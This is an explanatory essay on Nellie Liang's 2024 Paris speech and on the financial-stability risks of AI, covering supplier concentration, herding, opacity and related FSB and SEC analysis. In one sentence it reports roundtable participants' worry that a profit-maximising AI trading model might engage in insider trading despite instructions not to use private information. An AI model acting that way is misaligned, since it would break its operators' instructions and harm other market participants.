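# Nellie Liang on AI concentration, third-party reliance and herding in finance

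## Liang's Paris speech on AI in finance, May 2024

Nellie Liang is an American economist who worked for more than three decades at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. From 2010 to 2017 she was the first director of its Division of Financial Stability, which developed the Fed's policies for protecting the financial system's ability to keep lending, trading and making payments when it is hit by a shock. She was under secretary for domestic finance at the US Treasury from July 2021 to January 2025, according to Brookings' *Nellie Liang*, and from January 2023 she also chaired a committee of the Financial Stability Board. She is now a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, where she studies financial regulation and new technology in financial services.

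The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body where finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate on risks to the financial system. Its decisions are not binding, so national authorities decide whether to write rules about the dangers it identifies. Liang's committee, the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities, looks for weaknesses that a future shock could expose.

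The American counterpart is the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In December 2023, five months before Liang's speech, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen announced that FSOC had identified the use of AI in financial services as a vulnerability, as Fortune (2023) reported.

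A few terms recur in the debate she was joining. Suppose a bank rents its computing power from a cloud company and a language model from an AI developer. It now depends on outside suppliers for services it needs to operate, which is called third-party reliance. If most of its competitors rent from the same two companies, there is also supplier concentration, and a failure at either one can affect many firms at once.

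Herding is a different problem, in which many firms make the same trade or decision at the same time. It can happen even when every firm has its own supplier, if their models learned from similar data. Betsy Vereckey, a writer for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes it as people relying on the same information and so responding similarly. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, uses the term "market correlations" in *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* and gives the widespread use of similar AI models and training data as the example.

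Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Opacity increases this risk because a bank may be unable to see why a model gives a particular output, and a regulator may be unable to see which models and data banks rely on. Both problems are worse with generative AI, which produces text, code or images and usually runs on a large model trained by an outside developer.

### What Liang told the roundtable

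Liang spoke in Paris on 22 May 2024, at a roundtable that the FSB held with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that does economic research and sets standards. The FSB lists the speech as "Remarks on Artificial Intelligence in Finance" and gives Liang's positions at both the Treasury and the FSB committee. *FSB's Liang speaks on AI in finance* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, wrongly dates the speech to 4 June, probably because the text came out in June. The OECD's *AI in Finance Roundtable Agenda* (2024) lists Liang's keynote on the morning of 22 May.

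Orrick's account of the speech is the fuller of two summaries. The other, *FSB highlights importance of data quality in AI for financial stability* (2024), is mostly about data and comes from XBRL International, the organisation behind a data standard for business reporting. Neither summary quotes Liang directly or attributes to her an explicit warning about supplier concentration, herding or opacity, though the points they report touch on all three in places.

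Liang began with how financial firms use AI. According to Orrick, she said that AI has been around for many years and that generative AI could transform the sector further. Firms had explored AI to cut costs, raise productivity and develop new products. Her examples included automating back-office work, running customer-service chatbots and informing trading strategies. In each case, the advantage was that AI could process volumes and types of information that people could not practically analyse. XBRL International also mentions risk management and tailoring services to customers. A faulty trading model poses a much greater risk to financial stability than a failed chatbot that annoys a bank's customers, because the model can move prices that other firms depend on.

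Liang next discussed model risk, which Orrick describes as a prime issue for her. She proposed addressing it through careful design and robust data governance, meaning control over where data comes from, how accurate it is and who may use it. XBRL International's account stresses that the reliability of an AI system's output depends heavily on its underlying data, and that inaccurate or biased data can lead to flawed decisions.

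For example, a lender might train a model on loans from years when few people lost their jobs. The code has no errors, and the model predicts defaults well until unemployment rises and borrowers behave in ways that the training data barely contains. Better data governance might catch this, because the lender's staff can notice which years are missing from the data. That check is much harder with a rented language model, because the developer chose the training data and the lender may never see it. So Liang's remedy is strongest for models that firms build themselves and weaker for the generative systems that prompted the new interest in the subject.

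According to Orrick's summary, Liang said that AI may "introduce or amplify interconnections among financial firms", which could create risks to financial stability. Orrick does not report how she thought these links would form, but there are two obvious ways. Firms can share a supplier, so that an outage there stops work at many of them. They can also use similar models, which can lead many of them to sell the same asset on the same day and push its price down further than any of them expected.

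Other officials were more explicit than Liang. Two weeks after the Paris speech, in remarks published by the US Treasury (2024), Yellen spoke of the complexity and opacity of AI models and of interconnections that arise when many market participants rely on the same data and models. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, had warned about herding in 2023. Liang, a senior official in Yellen's department, probably meant something similar by "interconnections", but Orrick's sentence is compatible with either route or with both.

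Liang then turned to privacy, surveillance and bias in automated decisions. These mostly harm individual customers. Someone refused a mortgage because of a biased model is wronged even if the banking system is sound. Data connects these problems to the earlier part of the speech, since a model that learns from past lending decisions can also learn the prejudices in them.

On regulation, the two summaries differ in tone. Orrick has Liang explaining that existing frameworks could address these risks, and names three kinds:

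- principles of model risk management, under which a bank tests its models and keeps checking them in use;
- third-party risk management, under which it vets and monitors its suppliers;
- consumer protection laws.

Regulators would then need to assess whether AI brings new risks that call for adjustments. XBRL International reports that she advocated the "enhancement" of existing frameworks, which sounds like a firmer commitment to change. It also reports that she wanted regulators to "focus on amplifying known risks", but presumably she meant known risks that AI amplifies. Read that way, the two accounts are consistent. Regulators should first use existing rules to address the familiar risks that AI increases, and then look for new risks that those rules miss.

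The mention of third-party risk management is also the closest either summary comes to discussing shared suppliers. It suggests that Liang thought existing rules already covered dependence on outside companies, at least in part. But these rules apply to each firm separately, so a bank can vet its cloud provider thoroughly without knowing that many other banks use the same one.

The last subject was government's own use of AI. According to Orrick, policymakers would explore using AI to spot anomalies in data, counter illicit finance and improve fraud detection with comprehensive databases.

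### What the roundtable concluded about the same risks

After the keynote, participants from industry, academia and public authorities met in private under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. The FSB published the main findings on 30 September 2024 as *OECD – FSB Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Finance*. Because of the rule, none of the views in it can be credited to Liang, but they show how the participants treated the subjects she had raised.

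Participants were much more specific about suppliers, and called reliance on third-party providers a critical issue in the wider use of AI. Financial firms already had procedures for dealing with cloud companies and would have to extend them to the providers of AI models and data. Participants also wanted contracts to show where a supplier's product contains AI and what effect it has, since the financial firm remains accountable for the output. This partly fills the gap in the data-governance remedy, because a bank that cannot inspect a developer's training data can at least demand information about it. The summary does not discuss whether a small bank has the bargaining power to get an answer from a very large technology company.

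Participants also thought that concentration, third-party reliance and model risk were taking on "a new dimension" with recent AI. Greater dependence on data, cloud services and outside firms could worsen existing weaknesses in the financial system. Vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the supply chain, could magnify the effect. A bank might think it has spread its risk by buying computing from one firm and a model from another, then find that both firms belong to the same corporate group.

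Some participants expected the market for AI services to remain an oligopoly because they saw increasing returns to scale in models, cloud services and data analytics, meaning that the largest suppliers gain the most from growing further. They also worried that authorities relying on private companies for analysis might develop an increasingly one-sided view and lose sight of how instability spreads. A supervisor who buys risk analysis from a vendor that also serves the banks is likely to share the banks' blind spots. This complicates the last part of Liang's speech, because a government that adopts AI to monitor the financial system can become dependent on suppliers in the same way as the firms it monitors.

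Participants noted, however, that differences in how firms use AI might offset the effect of concentration, and they concluded that authorities should monitor the diversity of applications as well as the number of suppliers. The banks at the roundtable gave some support for this, reporting that they used small language models and trained them on their own proprietary data. Banks that start from the same developer's model could therefore still end up with systems that behave differently.

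That is a reasonable answer to the worry about herding but a poor one to the worry about outages, since all ten systems stop if they run on a cloud service that fails. The findings do not discuss herding by name, and application diversity is the closest they get to it. Participants raised a related danger, that trading algorithms could interact in ways that amount to market manipulation. They also worried that an AI model with the objective of maximising profit might engage in insider trading despite instructions not to use private information. They reasoned that nobody can specify every objective in advance in a system as complex as finance.

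Participants cited academic research in which machine learning, and sometimes generative AI, outperformed older methods in areas such as credit, financial prediction and portfolio allocation. The disadvantages were in explainability, robustness of output and computing costs. No simple metrics exist for these, so a firm that chooses the more accurate model cannot easily tell how much explainability it has given up. Participants also identified a growing risk in relying on an AI system for vital functions when nobody fully understands how it reaches its decisions. Their safeguards were mostly human: independent risk controls, audits, human involvement in decisions, and kill switches that shut a system down.

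Participants also observed that authorities had difficulty collecting the data they needed to monitor AI and assess the vulnerabilities it might create. This limits the other findings, because a regulator that does not know which banks use which models from which suppliers cannot tell whether concentration is high or whether diverse applications offset it.

Participants' views on regulation were close to Liang's, though they were somewhat more comfortable with current rules, which they thought sufficiently covered the use of AI in banking and insurance. The agenda describes that session as an exploration from the industry's perspective, so this view came at least partly from firms that would have to comply with stricter rules. Participants complained that some regulations treat generalised linear models as AI, which adds compliance work. These models are a standard statistical method that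 insurers have used for decades. Participants also feared regulatory arbitrage, in which an activity moves to a sector with looser rules. In the wider discussion, they supported applying existing frameworks on governance, data, risk management and operational resilience, including an FSB toolkit on third-party risk.

None of this seemed very urgent in May 2024, as participants judged that AI in finance did not yet look transformational. Firms were using it mainly to make particular tasks more efficient, much of the work was exploratory, and humans still oversaw automation. Banks used generative AI largely internally, for jobs such as summarising, translating and retrieving information. The shorter version of the findings, from the FSB (2024), adds that this was true "at least for regulated financial institutions". Less regulated firms, which participants elsewhere suspected of having an advantage,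 may have been further along.

The shorter version also leaves out supplier concentration. It keeps AI's potential to amplify interconnections among financial firms, in words nearly identical to Orrick's report of Liang's remarks, and also mentions the complexity and opacity of models and data. The calm assessment soon looked dated. By 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, was warning G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI models' capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards around them, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

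### Liang's other statements on AI

Liang returned to the subject within weeks, in much more general terms, when the Treasury asked the public on 6 June 2024 for information on the uses, opportunities and risks of AI in financial services. In the press release, which PYMNTS quoted, she described the Treasury as "spurring responsible innovation" and said that talking to interested parties improved its understanding of the technology. ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Requests Information on AI Uses, Opportunities & Risks in Finance Sector* included a further sentence, which gave the aim as fostering innovation while protecting "consumers, investors, and our financial system" from the risks of new technologies.

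The request coincided with a two-day conference on AI and financial stability that FSOC hosted with Brookings. In *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Sandra Lee said it was FSOC's first such event in almost a decade.

In December 2024, a month before Liang left office, the Treasury published a report on the answers it had received. The report found that AI could amplify certain risks, including those related to data privacy, bias and third-party providers. In an accompanying statement, quoted in Markets Media's *US Treasury Releases Reports on AI in Financial Services*, Liang again emphasized engagement, saying the Treasury was continuing to consult to "deepen its understanding" of how firms used AI and what the risks were. Statements like this, made to introduce a consultation, add little to the analysis in the Paris speech, but they fit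 its position on regulation, since a department that has yet to decide whether AI creates new risks has good reason to ask the firms that use it.

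## Dependence on a few suppliers in the FSB's 2024 and 2025 reports

Liang said in Paris that AI could amplify the links among financial firms, but Orrick's summary does not explain how. Six months later, on 14 November 2024, the FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described one such link in detail: dependence on outside suppliers in markets where only a few exist. The report listed this first among four main ways in which AI could make the financial system more fragile. The others were correlated behaviour in markets, cyber attacks, and weak control over models and data.

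Liang's connection to this report is close but indirect. The FSB appointed her to chair its vulnerabilities committee from 17 March 2023 (FSB, 2023), and its *Organisation Chart* (2024) still lists her in that post in October 2024. On its page *Vulnerabilities Assessment*, the FSB calls the committee its "main mechanism" for identifying and assessing financial system risks, so a study of AI vulnerabilities fell within its remit. However, neither the report nor the FSB's press release (2024) names the committee as the report's author. According to the press release, the work drew on the Paris roundtable. The report cites Liang's speech once, in a footnote about how hard it is to specify every objective for an AI system in advance. Its analysis of suppliers is therefore the FSB's, and none of its wording is Liang's, although she held a senior post there when it was published.

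### How a supplier's failure becomes a financial shock

Suppose a bank rents AI software from a small vendor to screen card payments for fraud. The vendor builds on a language model from an AI developer, which runs the model in a cloud company's data centres on chips from one designer. The bank has a contract only with the vendor. The FSB calls the companies further back in the chain "nth parties", and a bank can depend on one without knowing it.

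The FSB's October 2025 follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers.

| Layer | Examples of suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, TSMC | The highest of the five |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft | High; newcomers face large costs, and so do customers who want to leave |
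| Training data | Data aggregators, companies with many users | Favours companies that already hold a lot of data |
| Pre-trained models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek | Tends to be high because training is expensive |
| Applications | Makers of tools for particular tasks | Varies with the task |

Chips are the most concentrated layer, but a cloud outage is probably more dangerous in the short run. Models that ran only in one large cloud region would stop almost at once if it went down. Banks would feel a halt in Nvidia's chip shipments over months, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

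The harm from a stoppage depends first on what the bank uses the service for. The FSB calls a service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Losing a tool for summarising meetings would slow a bank's staff down, while a bank without its fraud screening has to choose between letting payments through unchecked and holding them back.

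It also depends on how quickly the bank can replace the supplier. Developers often offer closed models only through their own systems or particular cloud platforms, and a firm that has designed its software around one model may find it costly to switch. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to keep running because a bank can store its own copy. One participant at the Paris roundtable described a large institution that ran small language models on chips it owned. The FSB still expected many firms to choose the cloud, because it offers the computing power needed to customise large models and firms already know how to vet its security.

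If thirty banks use the same screening service, an outage could make all of them hold back payments for an afternoon. A company waiting for a customer's money then cannot pay its own bills, and a bank expecting incoming funds has to find cash elsewhere. Lenders that use the same cloud region may lose the models that assess borrowers, so they stop approving loans. Trading firms that lose the systems that measure their risk may stop trading until they know how exposed they are. With fewer buyers and sellers, prices move further. Each firm might have coped with its own outage if its competitors had been working normally.

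The FSB also mentions losses from the failure of systems that detect cyber attacks, which could leave many firms unable to see intruders at once. Another of its worries is shared coding tools, which engineers could soon use to maintain the software behind payments, insurance claims and loans. If one tool introduces a flaw at many banks, the flaw could remain after the tool is working again.

In 2024, lenders, insurers and asset managers already used AI in central parts of their business, such as credit decisions and claims processing, but the FSB had too little data to judge whether AI was essential there or merely helpful. Generative AI seemed to have little role in critical operations, and the FSB repeated that judgement in 2025. There is some early evidence, however, that AI outages can affect markets. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found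 robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests investors were already using ChatGPT to trade, but it is far from evidence that an outage could cause a financial crisis.

### The outage of July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a clear recent example of a shared-supplier failure, though it did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Thousands of organisations had each chosen a reputable security product, and the same fault reached all of them within minutes. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, staff at several banks could not log in, and the London Stock Exchange's news service could not publish company announcements.

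CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but recovery took days at some organisations, because many computers could not start and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Switching to another security supplier that morning would not have helped. If a cloud-hosted AI model failed, the supplier could restore it centrally, perhaps much faster, but the banks could only wait or fall back on another system.

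The CrowdStrike outage never became a financial crisis because the main stock exchanges and payment systems kept running. But it showed that a supplier's share of computers can understate its importance. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected less than 1% of all Windows computers, yet the damage was large because airlines, hospitals and banks needed those computers to operate.

### Whether large suppliers are safer

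There is still a good argument for relying on large suppliers. A major cloud company can afford more security engineers and spare data centres than most banks, and it sees attacks on many customers. A small lender that ran all its own systems would probably have more failures. The FSB accepts much of this argument. In 2024 it noted that working closely with one supplier could sometimes improve a firm's resilience, and in 2025 it listed better cyber and operational resilience among the benefits of well-resourced suppliers. It added that using too many suppliers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

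A shared supplier can make each bank safer but the banking system less safe. If ten banks run their own systems, and each fails independently on one day in 100, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in a hundred billion billion. If they all move to a cloud company that fails on one day in 1,000, each bank fails a tenth as often, but all ten fail together about once every three years.

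Real cases are less stark, because in-house systems often share software, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, and a large cloud company can usually confine a failure to one region. But a bank choosing a supplier has little reason to consider the harm that a simultaneous failure would do to everyone else. Returning to in-house systems would be a poor solution for most firms, and the FSB thought that for generative AI the realistic choice was often between an outside model and none. It would be more practical for banks to keep a tested fallback for the few services essential to payments, trading or lending.

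### What authorities can measure

The October 2025 report came after Liang had left. The FSB (2025) had appointed Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, to chair the vulnerabilities committee from 4 March. South Africa, then president of the G20 group of large economies, had asked how authorities could monitor AI in finance, so the FSB surveyed its members. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation.

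Some of the best public data come from surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In 2024 the top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use among the firms surveyed. The top three AI model suppliers made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Outside companies had implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17%.

The rise from 18% to 44% is a weak measure of danger because it is based on which suppliers firms named, not on how much work those suppliers' models do or how important that work is. The earlier survey was about machine learning and came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so some of the increase may reflect a new kind of product. The FSB also noted in its 2024 report that 58% of the firms approached for the 2022 survey had not responded, and that the sample leaned towards larger firms. The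 cloud figure is firmer evidence of concentration, though many of the services behind it may be unrelated to AI.

UK firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented by outside companies as highly material, but they ranked dependence on critical suppliers as the second most important systemic risk from AI, after cybersecurity. A firm can consider most of its own uses minor and still worry about where the industry is heading. Smaller firms may be more exposed than the UK averages suggest. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, found that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for AI applications.

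The FSB proposed a longer list of indicators, including:

- the share of AI applications that outside companies supply, and the share that run off a firm's own premises;
- registers of critical AI services and their suppliers;
- the number of critical services that depend on one supplier or a group of closely connected ones;
- the cost of switching to another supplier and the time it would take;
- the share of the financial sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI.

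Switching time is probably the most useful of these, but the FSB found little evidence that authorities examined in depth how easily firms could replace their AI services. It suggested comparing the price and performance of models on public leaderboards as a partial guide. The comparison can show that a good alternative exists, but a bank would still have to connect the new model to its systems and test it before using it.

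Even the simpler indicators are hard to collect. Some firms report a model they bought and modified as third-party, while others report it as their own, so a figure like the UK's 33% is less certain than it looks. Authorities that ask about criticality tend to rely on each firm's own judgement. A firm may have no formal contract for an open-source library or a downloaded model, so a search of its contracts can miss that dependence. The surveys generally do not reach the AI suppliers, many of which are outside financial regulators' remit. Fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. The FSB therefore encouraged authorities to combine data from many firms.

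Cheap open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 gave firms more choice, and in July 2025 six of the top 25 language models on one public leaderboard had open-source licences. At the same time, large technology companies were combining chips, cloud services and models, sometimes on terms that discouraged customers from using competitors' products. A bank that downloads an open model and runs it on a rented cloud no longer depends on a model supplier, but it still depends on the cloud provider.

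### Bailey's warning in August 2026

By August 2026 the FSB's most urgent concern had shifted from possible failures of AI services to the possibility that AI models could help attackers. Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* dates the letter to 28 August and quotes Bailey's warning that attacks could undermine confidence across the market, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". Phoebe Seers of Reuters described the concern as dependence on a few powerful technology companies.

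Concentration among suppliers matters even if they sell no AI, because a flaw in one common supplier's software may let an attacker into hundreds of banks. If AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers have an obvious reason to search the software of shared suppliers first.

Bailey wanted firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once, according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that firms should also be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. A bank can practise that with its own computers, but it cannot rebuild its cloud provider's data centres. Bailey therefore also called for resilience among critical technology suppliers and asked governments to support the safe release of models, according to the FSB (2026). The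 FSB was still considering what it could do within its mandate.

*A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that frontier models strengthen both cyber attack and defence, but that the costs may favour attackers. It recommends that organisations quickly adopt these models to review their code and fix weaknesses. This advice is sensible, but only a few companies make the most capable models, so banks that follow it may come to rely on the same developers for their security.

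Patching carries a risk too. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey told the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms should plan for a lasting increase in vulnerabilities and in the pace of patching. The damage would depend partly on how well firms and their suppliers handled the extra testing and recovery work. The July 2024 outage began with a faulty routine update from a supplier, and suppliers may make such mistakes more often if they have to issue more updates in less time.

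## Gary Gensler's herding warning beside Liang's

A shared AI supplier can cause trouble even when its service works perfectly, because the same model may lead many firms to sell at once. Gary Gensler was already making this argument before he ran the SEC. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), written while he was a professor at MIT, he and research assistant Lily Bailey warned that broad adoption of deep learning could make the financial system more uniform and more interconnected, and could widen gaps in regulation. Deep learning, the method behind today's large AI models, finds patterns in data through many layers of simple calculations.

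Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* summarises the paper's five routes to a crisis. One is data, because models built on the same datasets would probably make highly correlated predictions, "causing crowding and herding". Another is model design, for which the paper's precedent is the financial sector's reliance on three credit rating agencies before 2008. The comparison is apt because the agencies kept issuing ratings without an outage, but many of the ratings were wrong and investors everywhere had relied on them. The remaining routes are weak regulation, algorithms that coordinate across firms, and chatbots that give investment advice. If many customers took the same advice from similar chatbots, they could herd even if the firms did not.

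As SEC chair, Gensler added an economic reason to expect few models. In *Isaac Newton to AI*, Gensler (2023) told the National Press Club that companies were building their applications on top of large "base" models. The applications send data back, the base model improves, and the improvement attracts more applications. He thought this could leave one or a handful of AI platforms in control of the market. Financial firms might then make similar decisions because they were "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator" (a company that collects data from many places and sells it).

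Gensler (2024) made the same argument at Yale Law School in *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, using an example from the film *Her*. The film's AI assistant admits to a user that she is talking to 8,316 other people. Gensler asked his listeners to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one model or data source. He also noted that the three largest cloud companies already had ties to leading AI developers. In both speeches he said he was speaking for himself and not for the Commission.

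### Where Gensler and Liang differ

Gensler was much more specific about the cause. He named the shared model and the shared data source, whereas Liang, in Orrick's summary of the Paris speech, mentioned only "interconnections" among firms. Her department knew the argument. When the Treasury asked for public comments two weeks later, it listed monoculture, concentration and herding among the possible risks, according to NYU's *Treasury and FSOC Sharpen Focus on Risks of AI*. But that list does not show how much weight Liang herself gave to herding.

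Gensler sounded surer about concentration than about its consequences. At Yale he said "we're bound to see" a few dominant AI companies, but that AI "may" play a central role in a future crisis. The 2020 paper hypothesizes that deep learning "may lead to" more systemic risk, as quoted in Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, and concludes that this is "likely", as quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023). Liang said only that risks could arise, and neither official gave a probability.

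Gensler also sounded more urgent than Liang. Vereckey reports that Gensler told Bloomberg AI could cause "the crisis of 2032 or 2028", while the summaries of Liang's speech give no dates. But their timing may differ less than this suggests, since Gensler and Bailey had placed the danger at a mature stage of adoption, and Gensler's speeches were about what AI might do in future.

Gensler and Liang differed most clearly over whether regulators can catch herding by examining one firm at a time. Gensler thought that checks on each firm's models lowered overall risk but would not be enough, and that herding called for policies aimed at the whole system. Liang began with existing frameworks, most of which apply firm by firm, and left open whether they would need adjusting. Her position is compatible with his, but his is stronger on this point, as simple arithmetic can show.

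### Ten funds and one model

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from the speeches. Ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same bond, and each has a 10% chance of selling all of it on a given day. Expected sales are $1 billion a day (10 × 10% × $1 billion) whichever models the funds use. But the chance of a very large sale depends heavily on how many different models they use.

| | Ten independent models | Two independent models, five funds on each | One shared model |
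|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sales | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance that nobody sells | 35% | 81% | 90% |
| Chance that sales exceed $3 billion | 1.3% | 19% | 10% |
| Chance that all $10 billion is sold | One in ten billion | 1% | 10% |

In all three columns, each fund sells on one day in ten, so its risk manager, or a supervisor who examines only that fund, cannot tell which column it belongs to. The shared model even makes the market look calmer, because on nine days out of ten no fund sells.

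Adding a second model cuts the chance of the worst outcome from 10% to 1%. But if buyers can absorb only $3 billion of bonds a day, it also makes trouble more frequent, because a sale by either group of five exceeds that limit.

The example leaves out the fact that independent models still react to the same news, so one in ten billion is far too low for any real market. It also leaves out that a falling price can prompt firms outside the group to sell, which would make the shared-model case worse. But if the bond's issuer is about to default, all ten funds ought to sell, and a good shared model would only make them do it sooner. The harm comes when the model is wrong, or when the funds sell faster than anyone can buy.

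### How opacity hides the shared exposure

A supervisor has to know which models the funds use to tell which column a market is in. The funds themselves may not know whether their vendors all built on the same developer's model. Each fund also has good commercial reasons to keep its strategy secret from the other nine.

Explanations of models' predictions may not help supervisors detect herding. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England paper, compared deep learning models that shared their training data and differed only in minor settings, including the random numbers used to start training. The models made similar predictions, but the explanations for those predictions differed. A supervisor who compared explanations from ten funds could therefore conclude that the funds were making independent decisions when all ten were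 about to make the same trade.

The same Bank of England paper weakens one of Gensler's bolder claims. Axios quotes him as writing that if deep learning predictions were explainable, "they wouldn't be used in the first place". But the paper also tested simpler "glass-box" models, whose workings people can inspect, and found that they were about as accurate and gave stable explanations. At least for some tasks, then, a firm may be able to avoid much of the opacity with little loss of accuracy. Its own decisions would be easier to check, but a supervisor still couldn't learn from them what the other nine funds were doing.

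In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada recall that in 2008 nobody, supervisors included, had an overview of the whole market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of that year's crisis. They note that reporting has improved since then, but that authorities still keep their data separate and share little of it. Like the Paris participants, they worry about authorities depending on outside AI for their own analysis, and they propose running several engines from different vendors, trained on different data.

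### Whether AI models herd in experiments

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested the herding claim by repeating, with large language models, a classic experiment that earlier researchers had run on financial professionals. In such experiments, participants trade one after another. Each receives a private clue, which may be wrong, about an asset's value and sees the earlier trades. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and following the crowd. If several do so in a row, they start an information cascade, in which later traders learn almost nothing from the string of identical trades.

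The models herded less than the humans. They followed their private clues 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'.

The economist Haoyang Liu, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, discussed the study at a 2025 conference that the Dallas Fed held with CEMLA, a Latin American centre for central-bank research. Liu praised the analysis as very thorough and accepted that the fear of more herding "is not true in experiments", but doubted how much this said about financial stability:

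- The human results date from before 2009, and traders may have changed since.
- The study sets AI against people, while many real firms combine the two.
- Finance professionals help to produce training data for AI companies, so someone may simply have taught the models not to herd.
- Almost everything an AI model reads is public, which makes it unclear what its private information would be in a real market.

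Liu's point about private information is the most serious objection, because it means the experiment tested something different from what Gensler warned about. Hansen and Lee measured whether models copy other traders. In Gensler's scenario, firms act alike without needing to copy each other because they all receive the same signal. A test for copying would find none among the ten funds that share one model, since each follows the model rather than the other funds, but they would still sell $10 billion of bonds together.

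Other experiments bear more directly on whether AI traders behave alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put AI traders into a laboratory market where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The AI traders generally kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, which is the value of the payments it will make. But their final portfolios were also more alike than people's, which suggests their strategies were less varied. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested a wide range of models in markets with six traders and fifty rounds, and found that the models behaved very differently from one another. The paper suggests that markets in earlier studies may have been calm because too few kinds of agent were tested. If so, a market with many different models could be less calm than those studies implied, but its traders would also be less likely to make identical mistakes.

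*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. In its simulated markets, leading models tended to fail together, making trades that did nothing to correct a wrong price, and their failures became more correlated as the models became more capable. Yet adding AI traders brought prices steadily closer to the true value, regardless of model family.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose a better shared model cuts each fund's chance of selling from 10% to 2%. Expected sales fall to $200 million a day and most days are quieter, but all ten funds still sell together on one day in fifty. A measure of average accuracy would show the improvement but little of the remaining danger.

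None of these experiments reproduces a real panic, but Danielsson and Uthemann make a good theoretical case for what could happen in one. They treat an AI system as a rational agent that pursues whatever goal it has. In a crisis a bank's goal becomes survival, so its system might sensibly advise it to sell risky assets and stop lending to other banks. This leaves the other banks shorter of cash, which gives their systems more reason to offer the same advice. The results can be fire sales, bank runs and a collapse in lending.

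Rational behaviour does not prevent this, since a depositor who expects a run is right to withdraw early. AI traders could therefore still join a panic, even though they have been found to behave more like the rational traders in textbooks than people do. The models would also have few crises to learn from, because a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. But nobody has yet shown that AI makes panics worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no experiment has tested whether agents move together more under stress, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, calls simultaneous selling by similar models only "mechanistically plausible".

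### Similar models from different suppliers

Gensler's argument relies heavily on a market with few suppliers. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this is too narrow. In 2026 the FSB consulted on sound practices for firms that adopt AI. Better Markets complained in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the draft treated herding mainly as a by-product of shared providers. The group wanted the FSB to recognise similar models as a serious risk in their own right. If competing developers train on much the same data, firms with different suppliers can still make the same trades at the same time. In the ten-fund example, two models that nearly always agree belong in the last column of the table, even if rival companies built them.

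This is a gap in the supplier figures that authorities collect, because a register of contracts would show two suppliers and make the risk look lower. The group's main example is weaker. It cites a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025, in which simultaneous selling by algorithms triggered about $19.3 billion of forced liquidations and wiped out some 1.6 million accounts within an hour. In a forced liquidation, the exchange sells the position of a trader who borrowed to invest, because the collateral has run short. A fixed rule can do that without AI. The crash is good evidence that automated selling can cause more automated selling, but it provides little evidence about whether AI models make the same mistakes.

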